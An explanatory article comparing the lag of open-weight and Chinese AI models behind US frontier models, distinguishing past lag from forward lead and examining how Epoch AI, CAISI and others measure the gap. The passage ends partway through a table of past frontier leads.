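# How long the lead of frontier AI developers over open-weight and Chinese models will last: forecasting catch-up and measuring past lag

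## The two questions behind "how far behind?"

The most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models come from a handful of American companies, which sell access to their models but keep the models private. Other developers, many of them Chinese, reach the same level some months later and often publish their models for anyone to download. The length of that delay matters to governments that set export controls and to anyone who wants to know how long there is to prepare before a dangerous capability is available to everyone.

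People usually answer "how far behind?" with a single number. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. David Sacks, a former White House AI czar quoted by the non-profit 80,000 Hours, said the US was "only six to nine months ahead of China". These statements may answer different questions. Epoch's figure looks back from the best Chinese model on a given day to when American models reached the same level. "Ahead" is vaguer, and many listeners will take it to mean that China needs another six to nine months to reach the current US level. Scores and release dates are enough to measure the past lag, but the time China still needs has to be forecast, and it could be longer or shorter than the past lag even if every score is right.

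### The developers

The closed frontier developers are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. "Closed" means that customers send their requests to the developer's computers and never get a copy of the model's parameters, the billions of numbers, adjusted in training, that determine how the model behaves. The *frontier* at a given date is the best capability any leading developer has reached. By Epoch's measure, every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States.

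An *open-weight* model is one whose parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Once it is released, its developer cannot withdraw it or monitor what people do with it, so the first open-weight release of a capability is hard to undo. The strongest recent open-weight models are Chinese: DeepSeek's models, Moonshot's Kimi series, the GLM series from Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) and most of Alibaba's Qwen series. But Meta's Llama 4, Google's Gemma 3, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and several models from the French company Mistral are also open-weight.

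80,000 Hours divides Chinese developers into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and a few startups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, and notes that most of them make their best models freely available. People therefore often treat "Chinese" and "open-weight" models as the same group. Epoch AI observes that the US–China gap closely resembles the gap between closed and open-weight models, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight while frontier American models remain closed.

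Some Chinese models are not open-weight, though. Alibaba launched its flagship Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without releasing the weights. Epoch AI lists Qwen2.5-Max and Qwen3-Max, both from 2025, as available only through Alibaba's own service, so this is less of a departure from earlier Qwen flagships than *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) suggests. *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* (The Straits Times) reports the company's claim that Qwen4-Max beats both Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests. If independent tests show the same on a broader range of tasks, the best Chinese model will be one that nobody can download, and Chinese models will be closer to the frontier than open-weight models are. Any figure for the lag therefore needs to specify its *follower*, the group that is behind.

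### Putting capability on one scale

A comparison in months also needs a way to decide when two models are equally good. Developers and independent testers run models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Each benchmark covers one kind of skill, and a follower can match the frontier at coding while trailing badly in mathematics. A *capability index* combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score per model. It works a bit like a grade average adjusted for the difficulty of each exam, so models from 2023 and 2026 can be compared on the same scale.

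The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) comes up most often in this debate. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scores about 126 on it, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. According to Epoch AI, eight points is roughly the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. A rival, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, uses a different scale, so its points are not equivalent to ECI points. It gives more weight to coding and to agents, meaning models that carry out tasks over many steps. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, would call it an index of everyday usefulness rather than of general capability.

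A point on either scale also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of time. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reports that in late November 2026 the Artificial Analysis index had Claude Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading Chinese model on that list, at 47. How much time those 18 points represent depends on how fast the models are improving, and there are two speeds to choose from.

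### Lag, forward lead, time remaining, score gap

Four quantities are in play, and everyday speech uses "the gap" for all of them.

- The *score gap* is the difference between the frontier's best score and the follower's best score on one date. The unit is points.
- The *lag* is how long ago the frontier first had the capability that the follower's best model has now.
- The *forward lead* is the time from the date a frontier model appears until a follower first matches it.
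- The *time remaining* is the part of a forward lead that still lies ahead, counted from today.

scaling01 phrases the middle two as questions. The backward-looking one asks how long ago the frontier performed as the laggard does today, and the forward-looking one asks how long the laggard will need to reach today's best. People who say "the gap", scaling01 adds, typically mean the backward one.

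*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives most of these measures for June 2026. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 had an Artificial Analysis score of 51. The earliest closed model to score at least as high was GPT-5.4, so the lag was the 3.4 months between them. The best closed model on the list, Claude Fable 5, scored 60, which makes the score gap nine points. Fable 5's forward lead could not be measured yet because no open-weight model had matched it. A level that the frontier has reached and the follower has not is an *open gap*, and the lead at that level is still growing.

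In symbols, let F(t) be the best score that any frontier model has reached by date t, and L(t) the best score that any follower has reached by then. Both can only rise or stand still, because a new and weaker model does not erase an older and stronger one. Then

$$\text{score gap}(t) = F(t) - L(t)$$

$$\text{lag}(t) = t - \min\{s : F(s) \ge L(t)\}$$

$$\text{forward lead}(t) = \min\{u : L(u) \ge F(t)\} - t$$

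The minimum in the second line is the first date s on which the frontier reached the follower's present score. The minimum in the third line is the first date u on which the follower reaches the frontier's present score. As long as the follower trails, s is in the past and u is in the future. Forward leads are difficult to calculate because the formula requires values of L that do not exist yet.

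For a frontier model that appeared on an earlier date r, the time remaining as of today is its forward lead minus its age:

$$\text{time remaining}(r, t) = \text{forward lead}(r) - (t - r)$$

This matters because the best model on the market is rarely brand new. If a model has a forward lead of eight months and came out five months ago, three months of that lead are left.

### One catch-up, one number, two dates

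On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer. On 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) later, DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that matched o1-preview's scores on several benchmarks.

Those 4.3 months are both the forward lead as of September 2024 and the lag as of January 2025. In September, people could only guess at the figure, and in mid-November nobody could have said that 2.3 months remained. On 20 January, anyone could calculate it from the dates.

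The example is clean partly because of the benchmarks it uses. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis based on the machine-learning coding benchmark WeirdML, describes R1 as the first really capable open reasoning model but concludes that it did not catch up. On WeirdML, the lag therefore continued past January. R1 also never caught up with the frontier of its own time. Its release ended o1-preview's lead, but OpenAI had released the successor, o1, five weeks earlier, on 17 December 2024. o1 has an ECI of about 143 in Epoch AI's table, while R1 has an ECI of about 139 in Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries.

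The same is true of every catch-up. Each lag is the length of a lead that has ended, dated by when it ended. A lag of seven months today means that trailing models took seven months to match the frontier of seven months ago. It doesn't directly show how long today's frontier will stay ahead.

The date assigned to a lag can also change how a trend looks. According to Epoch AI, the first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 on the ECI came in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4. Dating that lag to GPT-4's release in March 2023 places it early in the race, while dating it to May 2024 makes Chinese models look far behind only eight months before R1.

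### The straight-line case

Suppose that both groups improve at a steady rate, the frontier by a points a year and the follower by g points a year, and that the score gap today is D. Set today's date to zero and put today's frontier score at zero as well, since the origin of the scale is arbitrary. Then

$$F(t) = a t, \qquad L(t) = g t - D$$

The follower's score today is −D. The frontier was at −D when a·t = −D, so the lag is D/a years. The follower will reach zero, the frontier's score today, when g·t = D, so the forward lead is D/g years.

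$$\text{lag} = \frac{D}{a}, \qquad \text{forward lead} = \frac{D}{g}$$

So the lag is the score gap divided by the frontier's speed, and the forward lead is the same gap divided by the follower's speed. If D = 8 points, a = 16 points a year and g = 12 points a year, the lag is 8/16 of a year, or six months, and the forward lead is 8/12 of a year, or eight months. A reader who takes "six months behind" to mean that the follower will reach the frontier's current score in six months will expect it two months too early.

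Changing only the follower's speed shows how little the lag has to do with it:

| Follower's pace (points a year) | Lag | Forward lead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 months | 12 months |
| 12 | 6 months | 8 months |
| 16 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 20 | 6 months | 4.8 months |

If both trends are straight lines, the lag and the forward lead are equal exactly when a = g. If the frontier is faster, the forward lead is longer than the lag, and the score gap widens. For example, if the frontier gains 16 points a year and the follower gains 12, a gap of eight points grows to 12 after a year. The lag is then nine months and the forward lead is 12 months. If the follower is faster, the forward lead is shorter than the lag, and the follower eventually overtakes the frontier.

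These round numbers are fairly realistic. Epoch AI measured an average score gap of eight points between the best closed and best open-weight models from January to late May 2026, and it estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since September 2024. Dividing the gap by that pace gives a lag of just under seven months. The measured lag for the same period was four months, or six under a stricter rule for what counts as a match. The straight-line formula shows how gap, pace and lag are related, but it is a poor substitute for measuring the lag directly, because scores jump with each new model and have error bars.

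Which group is improving faster depends on the index. On the trend lines that scaling01 fitted in July 2026, Chinese models never catch up with American ones on the ECI but overtake them in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index. The choice of index can therefore determine whether the lag underestimates or overestimates the forward lead.

### What a jump at the frontier does

In the example with a six-month lag, if a frontier developer releases a model today that is six points better than anything before it, the score gap grows from eight points to 14. The lag stays at six months because neither the follower's best model nor the date on which the frontier first passed that model's score has changed. The forward lead grows from eight months to 14 months (14/12 of a year).

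The lag starts to reflect the jump only after eight months. Until then, the follower is climbing through levels that the frontier had passed before the jump, and its lag grows from six months to eight, as it would have without the jump. The follower then starts on the six points that the frontier covered in a single day. The frontier reached all of those levels on the same date, so the lag grows by a month every month until it reaches 14.

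Claude Mythos Preview is a real but milder case of this kind. Anthropic released it to a restricted group on 7 April 2026. It has no official ECI score, but scaling01 estimated one of about 161 by converting Anthropic's own version of the index. GPT-5.4 Pro, released a month earlier, scores about 158. When Moonshot announced the open-weight Kimi K3 in July, scaling01 estimated its lag at about five months and noted that Mythos Preview did not affect this estimate because Kimi K3 was far from matching it.

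This assumes that the follower keeps climbing at its own pace whatever the frontier does, but it might instead copy the frontier. If it retraces the frontier's path with a constant delay c, then L(t) = F(t − c) at every date, including future ones. The follower then reaches today's frontier score at or before date t + c. Wherever each step has a clear date, the lag and the forward lead are both c, even when the frontier jumps, because the follower jumps too. R1 looks a lot like this, since the reasoning models were a sudden advance and DeepSeek had an answer to the first of them in 4.3 months. Much of the disagreement about forward leads is over whether the follower is closer to climbing at its own speed or to repeating the leader's moves after a delay.

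### From a lag to a prediction

People often switch between the lag and the forward lead, usually without saying so. In December 2026, a text by 80,000 Hours on Chinese AI reported a lag of six and a half months, based on when American models had scored about as well as China's best models across dozens of tests. A few lines later, it gave a forward lead, telling readers worried about today's most powerful American AI to "expect it from China about six months later".

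Inferring future catch-up time from past lag is valid only if the follower will take as long to reach today's frontier score as has passed since the frontier had the follower's current score. This would happen if both scores rose linearly at the same rate, or if the follower copied the frontier's progress after a constant delay. The record gives the second idea some support, since Chinese models have never been far behind, but Epoch AI found that the lag has varied between four and 14 months since 2023.

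The follower must also keep the means that let it keep up in the past. The text from 80,000 Hours, which gives the best argument against its own shortcut, reports an estimate that China's computing power alone would leave it about 13 months behind. It credits the smaller actual lag largely to *distillation*, the practice of training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China six to seven months behind now, and 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not closely follow American ones. A lag measured in 2026 therefore reflects help that may not continue. At the end of November Tom's Hardware reported that tighter rules on renting chips abroad, together with better defences against distillation, might widen the gap to as much as nine months.

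The answer also depends on what "it" refers to. An average lag over dozens of tests may not hold for the particular capability that worries someone. For cyberattacks, the two are similar. The 16 October 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the top open-weight model on a cyber version of the index, level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. But this is also a past lag, and using it to forecast requires the same assumptions. "The most powerful American AI today" may also be an unreleased model, so ChinaTalk's author adds a personal estimate of two months to the American lead.

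Six months is still a reasonable guess. With no other information, the last completed lead is a sensible place to start, and in the straight-line example it was off by only two months. But the guess has already failed for Mythos Preview, the model that 80,000 Hours itself puts forward. Six and a half months after its launch is late October 2026, and in December 80,000 Hours still expected a Chinese model of that quality "within months".

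## How the lag is measured, and why the figures differ

When DeepSeek released its open-weight model V4 Pro in April 2026, estimates of its lag ranged from two months to eight. DeepSeek's own benchmark results put it level with American models that were about two months old. yaroslavvb, using the Artificial Analysis index, matched it to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was 2.2 months older. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated a lag of about eight months. All three had the same release dates but used different tests and different rules for calling two models equal. Those two choices account for most of the disagreement about the lag in general.

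### Epoch AI's daily look-back

The best-known estimate for open-weight models comes from the ECI. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score so far, found the most recent date on which the best frontier model was not significantly better, and counted the days since then. The average lag was four months.

ECI scores are estimates from a limited set of benchmark results, so Epoch AI tests whether the gap between two models is significant by resampling those results. It repeatedly draws results at random from the full set, with some repeated and others left out, and recalculates every model's score each time. If the open-weight model beats an older frontier model in at least 5 per cent of the recalculations, Epoch AI counts it as having plausibly caught up.

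Take 30 April 2026 as an example. The best open-weight model in Epoch AI's table was Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, with a score of 151.6. The best closed model, GPT-5.5 Pro, had 159.4. The score gap was therefore 7.8 points, close to the average of eight that Epoch AI reports for the whole period. The lag depends on which older model counts as K2.6's equal:

| Closed model | ECI | Time at the frontier | Lag on 30 April if Kimi K2.6 is its equal |
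|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | August to 18 November 2025 | 5.4 months |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.5 | 18 November to 11 December 2025 | 4.6 months |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.2 | 11 December 2025 to 5 February 2026 | 2.8 months |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.9 | 5 to 19 February 2026 | 2.3 months |

K2.6 outscores GPT-5 but not Gemini 3 Pro, so the lag without tolerance is 5.4 months. That is already less than the 6.6 months the straight-line formula gives with Epoch AI's pace of 14 points a year.

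The difference arises because the frontier advances in steps. It barely moved for more than three months after GPT-5, then jumped on 18 November 2025 with Gemini 3 Pro. The look-back starts counting at the jump, so none of the wait between those two releases counts toward the lag. If the frontier had risen smoothly between them, it would have passed 151.6 points in late September, and K2.6 would have been about seven months behind.

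The tolerance shortens the measured lag even more. Without it, Epoch AI's average would be six months instead of four. In the table, Gemini 3 Pro scores less than two points above K2.6, and counting the two as tied shortens the lag by almost a month. Counting K2.6 as tied with GPT-5.2 Pro, which scores another 0.7 points higher, shortens it by nearly two more months. Such ties occur easily because K2.6's score is uncertain, with Epoch AI's interval running from 148.4 to 159.3.

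The rule can only move a follower's match to a later date, which shortens the measured lag, even though a model such as K2.6 could just as well be a little worse than its score suggests. As a result, a model with few benchmark results, and so a wide interval, can get a shorter lag than a thoroughly tested model with the same score. Four months is therefore closer to the shortest lag compatible with the data, and six is the better central estimate for early 2026. Even six may be low because, as Epoch AI notes, open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers do not always release their most capable models.

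### Three months for open-weight models, seven for Chinese ones

In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average lag of open-weight models at three months (3.5 before rounding, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.1 to 5.3) and the average score gap at seven points. Its May estimate of four months does not by itself show that the lag grew, because the two figures cover different periods and Epoch AI averaged them differently. The October figure covers almost three years and is an average over capability levels. For each ECI score, Epoch AI measured how long open-weight models had taken to reach it after closed ones. The May figure covers five months and is an average over days.

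Ties also affected the October figure. Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, scored 128, and the best closed model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130. Epoch AI treated them as level, so the gap counted as closed for about seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September.

Models' scores also change between editions of the ECI table. The July 2025 version of Kimi K2 scored 135 in the October 2025 table and 141 in the May 2026 table, while GPT-5 scored 150 in both. Older closed models also gained (OpenAI's o3 rose three points), which offsets some of the effect on the measured lag. Still, six points equal about five months of frontier progress, so a model's measured lag can change noticeably after release even if the model doesn't.

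Epoch AI's comparison of the two countries found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025. That is twice the October figure for open-weight models over nearly the same period, although the leading Chinese models are almost all open-weight. Most of the difference probably comes from how the lags were averaged. In both comparisons, a follower first matched GPT-4 in May 2024, after 14 months. That wait covers more than a year of days but only a few points on the scale, so it raises an average over days, which Epoch AI used for the Chinese figure, much more than an average over levels.

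Epoch AI also used a tighter tolerance for the comparison of countries, treating two models as equal only if their scores were within one point of each other. In December 2025 the best Chinese models scored about 145.3 and o3 scored 146.8, so the gap of about 1.5 points was too wide to count as a tie. Epoch AI therefore still measured the lag from o3's release in April, which made it more than eight months. A slightly looser tolerance would have made the measured lag considerably shorter.

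So nobody should subtract three from seven and conclude that Chinese models are four months behind other open-weight models.

### Item response theory and CAISI's eight months

CAISI treats AI models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Item response theory (IRT), a statistical method from psychological testing, estimates the students' abilities and the questions' difficulties together, from the whole grid of right and wrong answers. CAISI uses the simplest version. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* is

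$$p_{ij} = \sigma(\theta_i - \delta_j), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has an even chance. The odds of success, p/(1 − p), come to e to the power of θ − δ. When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels out:

$$\frac{\text{odds of model 1}}{\text{odds of model 2}} = e^{\theta_1 - \theta_2}$$

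A single difference in ability therefore describes how two models compare on every task, easy or hard. This is convenient but a strong assumption, because a model that is good at mathematics and poor at hacking still gets one θ. The ECI comes from a statistical model of the same family. As scaling01 explains, that model gives each benchmark a difficulty and a slope, which describes how sharply scores respond to ability.

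CAISI rescales θ so that every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. It calls the result an Elo score, after the chess rating, in which 400 points mean ten times the odds; the two conventions agree apart from rounding. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 800 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a day earlier, scores 1260. The 460-point difference gives GPT-5.5 at least 12 times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time.

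To estimate the gap in months, CAISI fitted one trend line to the leading American models and another to the leading Chinese models, using 16 benchmarks and 35 models in total, and found the American line roughly eight months ahead. Comparing individual models gives a similar answer, since V4 Pro performs about as well as GPT-5, which was released in August 2025.

GPT-5.5's score does not affect that direct match. If GPT-5.5 had scored 1100, V4 Pro would still be level with GPT-5, and eight months behind. CAISI's table lists Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, at 999 points, so more than half of the 460 points lie between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, two American models released 11 weeks apart.

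### The dispute over private tests

CAISI's results for the nine benchmarks in its main table show where V4 Pro loses ground:

| Benchmark | Domain | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Cyber | 71% | 32% |
| PortBench | Software engineering | 78% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software engineering | 81% | 74% |
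| GPQA-Diamond | Natural sciences | 96% | 90% |
| FrontierScience | Natural sciences | 79% | 74% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 97% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 96% |

The two models are within seven percentage points of each other on six benchmarks. V4 Pro trails by more than 30 points on the other three, which DeepSeek did not include in its own report. CAISI weights its five domains equally, and cyber and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each in this table. If these nine benchmarks were the whole suite, the three with large gaps would carry half the total weight. The trend lines use 16 benchmarks, so the share there may differ, but weighting every benchmark equally would produce a smaller gap.

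Outsiders cannot check all of CAISI's results, because CAISI has not published PortBench, a test it built to measure whether a model can rewrite command-line tools in another programming language. A commenter in the Hacker News discussion *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* suggested that either DeepSeek had tuned V4 Pro for public benchmarks and the model is weaker on unseen tasks, or the US government had found American models to be best at tests that only the government can run. The commenter would not be surprised if a Chinese-led evaluation reached the opposite conclusion.

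CAISI states that it committed to its overall suite in advance and did not pick benchmarks by their results. Doing so prevents an evaluator from running 30 tests and reporting only the nine that give the results it wants. The suite could still happen to favor American models, and outsiders still cannot rerun PortBench.

Other details of the evaluation matter more. V4 Pro also trails by 33 points on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles that belongs to the ARC Prize Foundation, not the government. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, so a badly configured copy of the model probably doesn't explain the gap. However, the widest margin in the table is the least reliable, because CAISI ran V4 Pro on only some of the CTF-Archive-Diamond tasks and used the IRT model to estimate its results on the rest.

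The suspicion carries less weight because both CAISI and people outside the government have found a larger lag on private tests.

### Counting threshold crossings

An analysis from May 2026 measures the lag separately on each of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private, instead of using an index. On most of them, the analysts set a threshold at every 5 per cent of the score. Each data point is the time between the first closed model crossing a threshold and the first open-weight model crossing it, dated to the release of the open-weight model. For example, where o1-preview was the first closed model to cross a threshold and DeepSeek's R1 was the first open-weight model, the lag is 4.3 months, dated January 2025. If the same two models are first at several thresholds of one benchmark, the pair counts only once. There are about 110 data points in all.

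On public benchmarks, open-weight models were about four to six months behind. On private benchmarks they were eight to ten months behind.

One release can close several gaps of different lengths. Kimi K2.5, for example, closed a gap of about ten months on ARC-AGI-2, although the model as a whole was less than ten months behind the frontier. Epoch AI's daily look-back would record only the most recent frontier level that K2.5 had matched. The threshold method also records older gaps that no open-weight model had closed until then, so it tends to produce longer lags. Epoch AI's October 2025 average over capability levels applies the same idea to a single index.

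The difference between public and private benchmarks is the analysis's most important result. Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so they can end up in a model's training data (known as contamination). A developer can also keep adjusting a model until its score on a well-known test goes up. The analysts suspect that open-weight developers do some of both, and more than closed developers do. That would also explain why V4 Pro looked two months behind in DeepSeek's own report.

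But the private figure has problems too, and most of them make the lag look longer than it is:

- **Degraded hosting.** Testers who want to keep their questions secret often avoid the Chinese developers' own services. They run the open-weight models through other companies, which promise not to store any data. These companies sometimes introduce bugs that make a model slightly worse, and the damage is hard to detect.
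- **Winner's curse.** The first model to cross a threshold has often had a lucky run. Testers usually run more closed models than open-weight ones, so closed models get more chances to be lucky, and the clock starts too early.
- **Leaks on the closed side.** OpenAI has had access to part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, and the ARC tasks reach closed developers whenever someone tests a model through their services. If this has raised the closed models' scores, they crossed the thresholds too soon.

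The data are also incomplete, because few benchmarks cover every important model. For each threshold, the analysts had Claude Opus 4.7 judge whether the first model on record as reaching it was plausibly the real first. They then overruled some of these judgments by hand, always to accept more data points. Many of the older scores come from the developers themselves.

CAISI ran V4 Pro on processors it rented itself, with the settings DeepSeek recommends, and still found deficits of more than 30 points on ARC-AGI-2 and PortBench, so bad hosting can't fully explain the gap. An estimate of about eight months for unfamiliar tasks seems credible, and ten months seems on the high side. The analysts guess, without data, that the lag is larger still on real work, because closed developers have more business customers to learn from.

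They also ran the analysis with Chinese open-weight models only. The results were nearly the same for the period since July 2024, when Llama 3.1 came out, but the gap was clearly larger before that.

Whether the lag has grown or shrunk since early 2025 depends on the measure. In the threshold analysis, it was smallest around R1, in January 2025, and has grown since on both public and private benchmarks. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb finds almost the reverse: the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024, less than four weeks before R1, and then fell to between two and three and a half months. Part of the reason may be that yaroslavvb used the June 2026 version of the index for all the older models as well. Its tests are hard for today's models, and early models score so low on them that, as yaroslavvb warns, their order is noisy. The threshold analysis shows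 the same trend on two separate sets of benchmarks, which is some reason to trust it more, but not a strong one.

### Did Kimi K3 close the gap?

After Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* opened with the claim that America's commanding lead in advanced AI was gone. The evidence came from Arena, a site that ranks models by users' preferences between pairs of answers. Kimi K3 had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest American flagships, in Arena's front-end coding tests. In the broader text ranking, it ranked above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, and cost 40 per cent less.

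scaling01 then put K3 on two indices. Since no American model had exactly K3's score, scaling01 took the nearest model above it and the nearest one below it and calculated the time since each release. On the Artificial Analysis index K3 came between Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old, and Fable 5, which was 37 days old. That gives a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months. On the ECI it came between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which gives 4.4 to 5.3 months.

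scaling01 prefers to fit a smooth curve to each country's releases and measure the distance between the curves, because this treats both sides alike and does not depend on which two models happen to be nearby. The price is that a curve hides a real break in the trend, and K3's admirers believed they were looking at one. By this method K3's lag is longer on both indices.

| Yardstick | Kimi K3's lag |
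|---|---|
| Arena, front-end coding | None |
| Artificial Analysis, nearest models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis, fitted curves | 2.9 months |
| Preliminary ECI, nearest models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Preliminary ECI, fitted lines | 6.1 months |
| FrontierMath | More than 7 months |

The FrontierMath row comes from Epoch AI's early tests, in which K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro from December 2025. The ECI rows use an unofficial score of 155.5, which scaling01 calculated from the first benchmark results, with a 90 per cent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. Before those results came in, scaling01 had predicted an ECI of 158.3 from K3's Artificial Analysis score. The difference of almost three points equals more than two months of progress at the frontier's pace. It also fits the general pattern that K3 did better on the tests in the Artificial Analysis index than on the ones Epoch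 AI runs.

The choice of tests explains most of the differences in the table. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks, and K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agents. None tested cyber skills or the handling of very long texts, and scaling01 found no serious mathematics among them. Agents and short coding problems also make up 58 per cent of the Artificial Analysis index. K3 was at the frontier in building web pages and in writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, but it was half a year behind in other fields.

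Axios contrasted K3 with CAISI's April finding that DeepSeek's best model was eight months behind, and suggested that the lead might have collapsed far faster than expected. But the two results come from different measures. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag calculated by the same rule was 2.2 months for DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April, 3.4 for GLM-5.2 in June and 1.2 for K3 in July. K3's lag was the shortest yet on that index by one month, a much smaller change than the collapse Axios suggested.

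No Chinese model has led on the ECI, but a lag of four to six months is small by most standards. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* therefore goes too far in saying that the ECI has consistently shown China to be nowhere close to catching up. It attributes the contrary impression to people still living in the "DeepSeek shock" of early 2025, but a company that mainly wanted web pages built could reasonably have said in July that the gap was gone.

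### Why a gap in per cent is not a number of months

Some of the most optimistic figures for China are percentages. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a performance gap of 15 per cent early in the year, about 9 per cent in May and about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The article also cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which put the gap at 2.7 per cent in March and called it "effectively closed". The two sets of figures can both be right only if the organisations were measuring different things, since Bloomberg's gap was still about 9 per cent two months after Stanford's was 2.7 per cent.

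The size of a gap expressed as a percentage of a capability score depends on the scale's arbitrary zero point. On 30 April Kimi K2.6 was 4.9 per cent below GPT-5.5 Pro on the ECI. If Epoch AI subtracted 100 from every score, the gap would be 13 per cent, even though the differences in points and the dates would stay the same.

Plain test scores have a natural zero, but they also have a ceiling. In CAISI's table, V4 Pro is 3 per cent below GPT-5.5 on the mathematics contest SMT 2025 and 42 per cent below it on ARC-AGI-2. When the best models are close to full marks on a benchmark, the percentage gap between them is small however long ago the leader got there, because the leader has little room to improve. The average gap across many such benchmarks will shrink as scores approach the ceiling, even if the follower is always eight months behind.

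Converting a percentage gap, or a gap in points, into a lag requires a dated history of the frontier on the same test. Stanford's "effectively closed" gap dates from March 2026, in the middle of the period for which Epoch AI measured a lag of four months, or six without the tolerance. These findings can both be true, because when the frontier gains only 14 points a year on a scale where the best models score about 155, a gap of a few per cent is equivalent to a lag of a few months.

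### The figures for late 2026

Epoch AI's most recent average for open-weight models on the general ECI ends in May, before Kimi K3 and the American releases of the summer and autumn. Its later results cover narrower sets of skills. In September it reported a lag of about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses 60 photos of IKEA furniture during assembly. The best score on that test had risen from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, so a follower seven months behind was missing a large part of that progress. On Epoch AI's cyber index, the lag was six to seven months in October.

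Tom's Hardware reported a gap of 18 points on the Artificial Analysis index at the end of November. That is twice the gap between Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.2 in June, but Artificial Analysis revised the index between the two dates. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47 in November, below GLM-5.2's 51 in June, and China's leading model is unlikely to have become worse. The 18 points cannot be converted into a lag without the release dates and revised scores of older American models. The gap was still not negligible, since it amounted to 28% of Claude Fable 5.2's score, whereas China Daily had reported a gap of 3% seven weeks earlier.

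People's own estimates vary just as widely. In the same China Daily article, Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, puts the gap at two to three months. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* puts it at six and a half months, and ChinaTalk puts it at six to seven. ChinaTalk's figure is based mainly on Epoch AI's seven-month average, so it is not a separate measurement. The data behind that average end in December 2025.

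## How long past frontier models kept their lead

A frontier model's forward lead ends when a follower matches the model, and the length of the lead is then known. Enough of these past leads give a *base rate*, a starting guess for how long a new frontier model will stay ahead. Making this guess doesn't require a theory about chips or distillation. The record since GPT-4 is short and messy, but it suggests a lead of about seven months, with a range of four to 14.

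### Thirteen leads on one index

The table below lists the main models that raised the frontier, starting with GPT-4. It leaves out intermediate versions such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-5 Pro. A model matches another on the ECI only if its score is equal or higher, so a slightly lower score doesn't count. Scores for frontier models up to March 2025 come from Epoch AI's May 2026 edition, and scores for later ones come from the June edition, which added Claude Fable 5. The end date for GPT-4's lead is the one Epoch AI reported in its own comparisons.

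Some rows use other measures. WeirdML is the coding benchmark from the previous sections. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro about level with GPT-5 and, in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2.

| Frontier model | Released | Yardstick | First open-weight match | First Chinese match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | ECI | 14 months (May 2024) | 14 months (May 2024) |
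| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | WeirdML | 16.3 months (Llama 3.1-405B) | not reported |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | ECI | 6.2 months (DeepSeek V3) | same model |
| o1-preview | 12 Sep 2024 | ECI | 4.3 months (DeepSeek R1) | same model |
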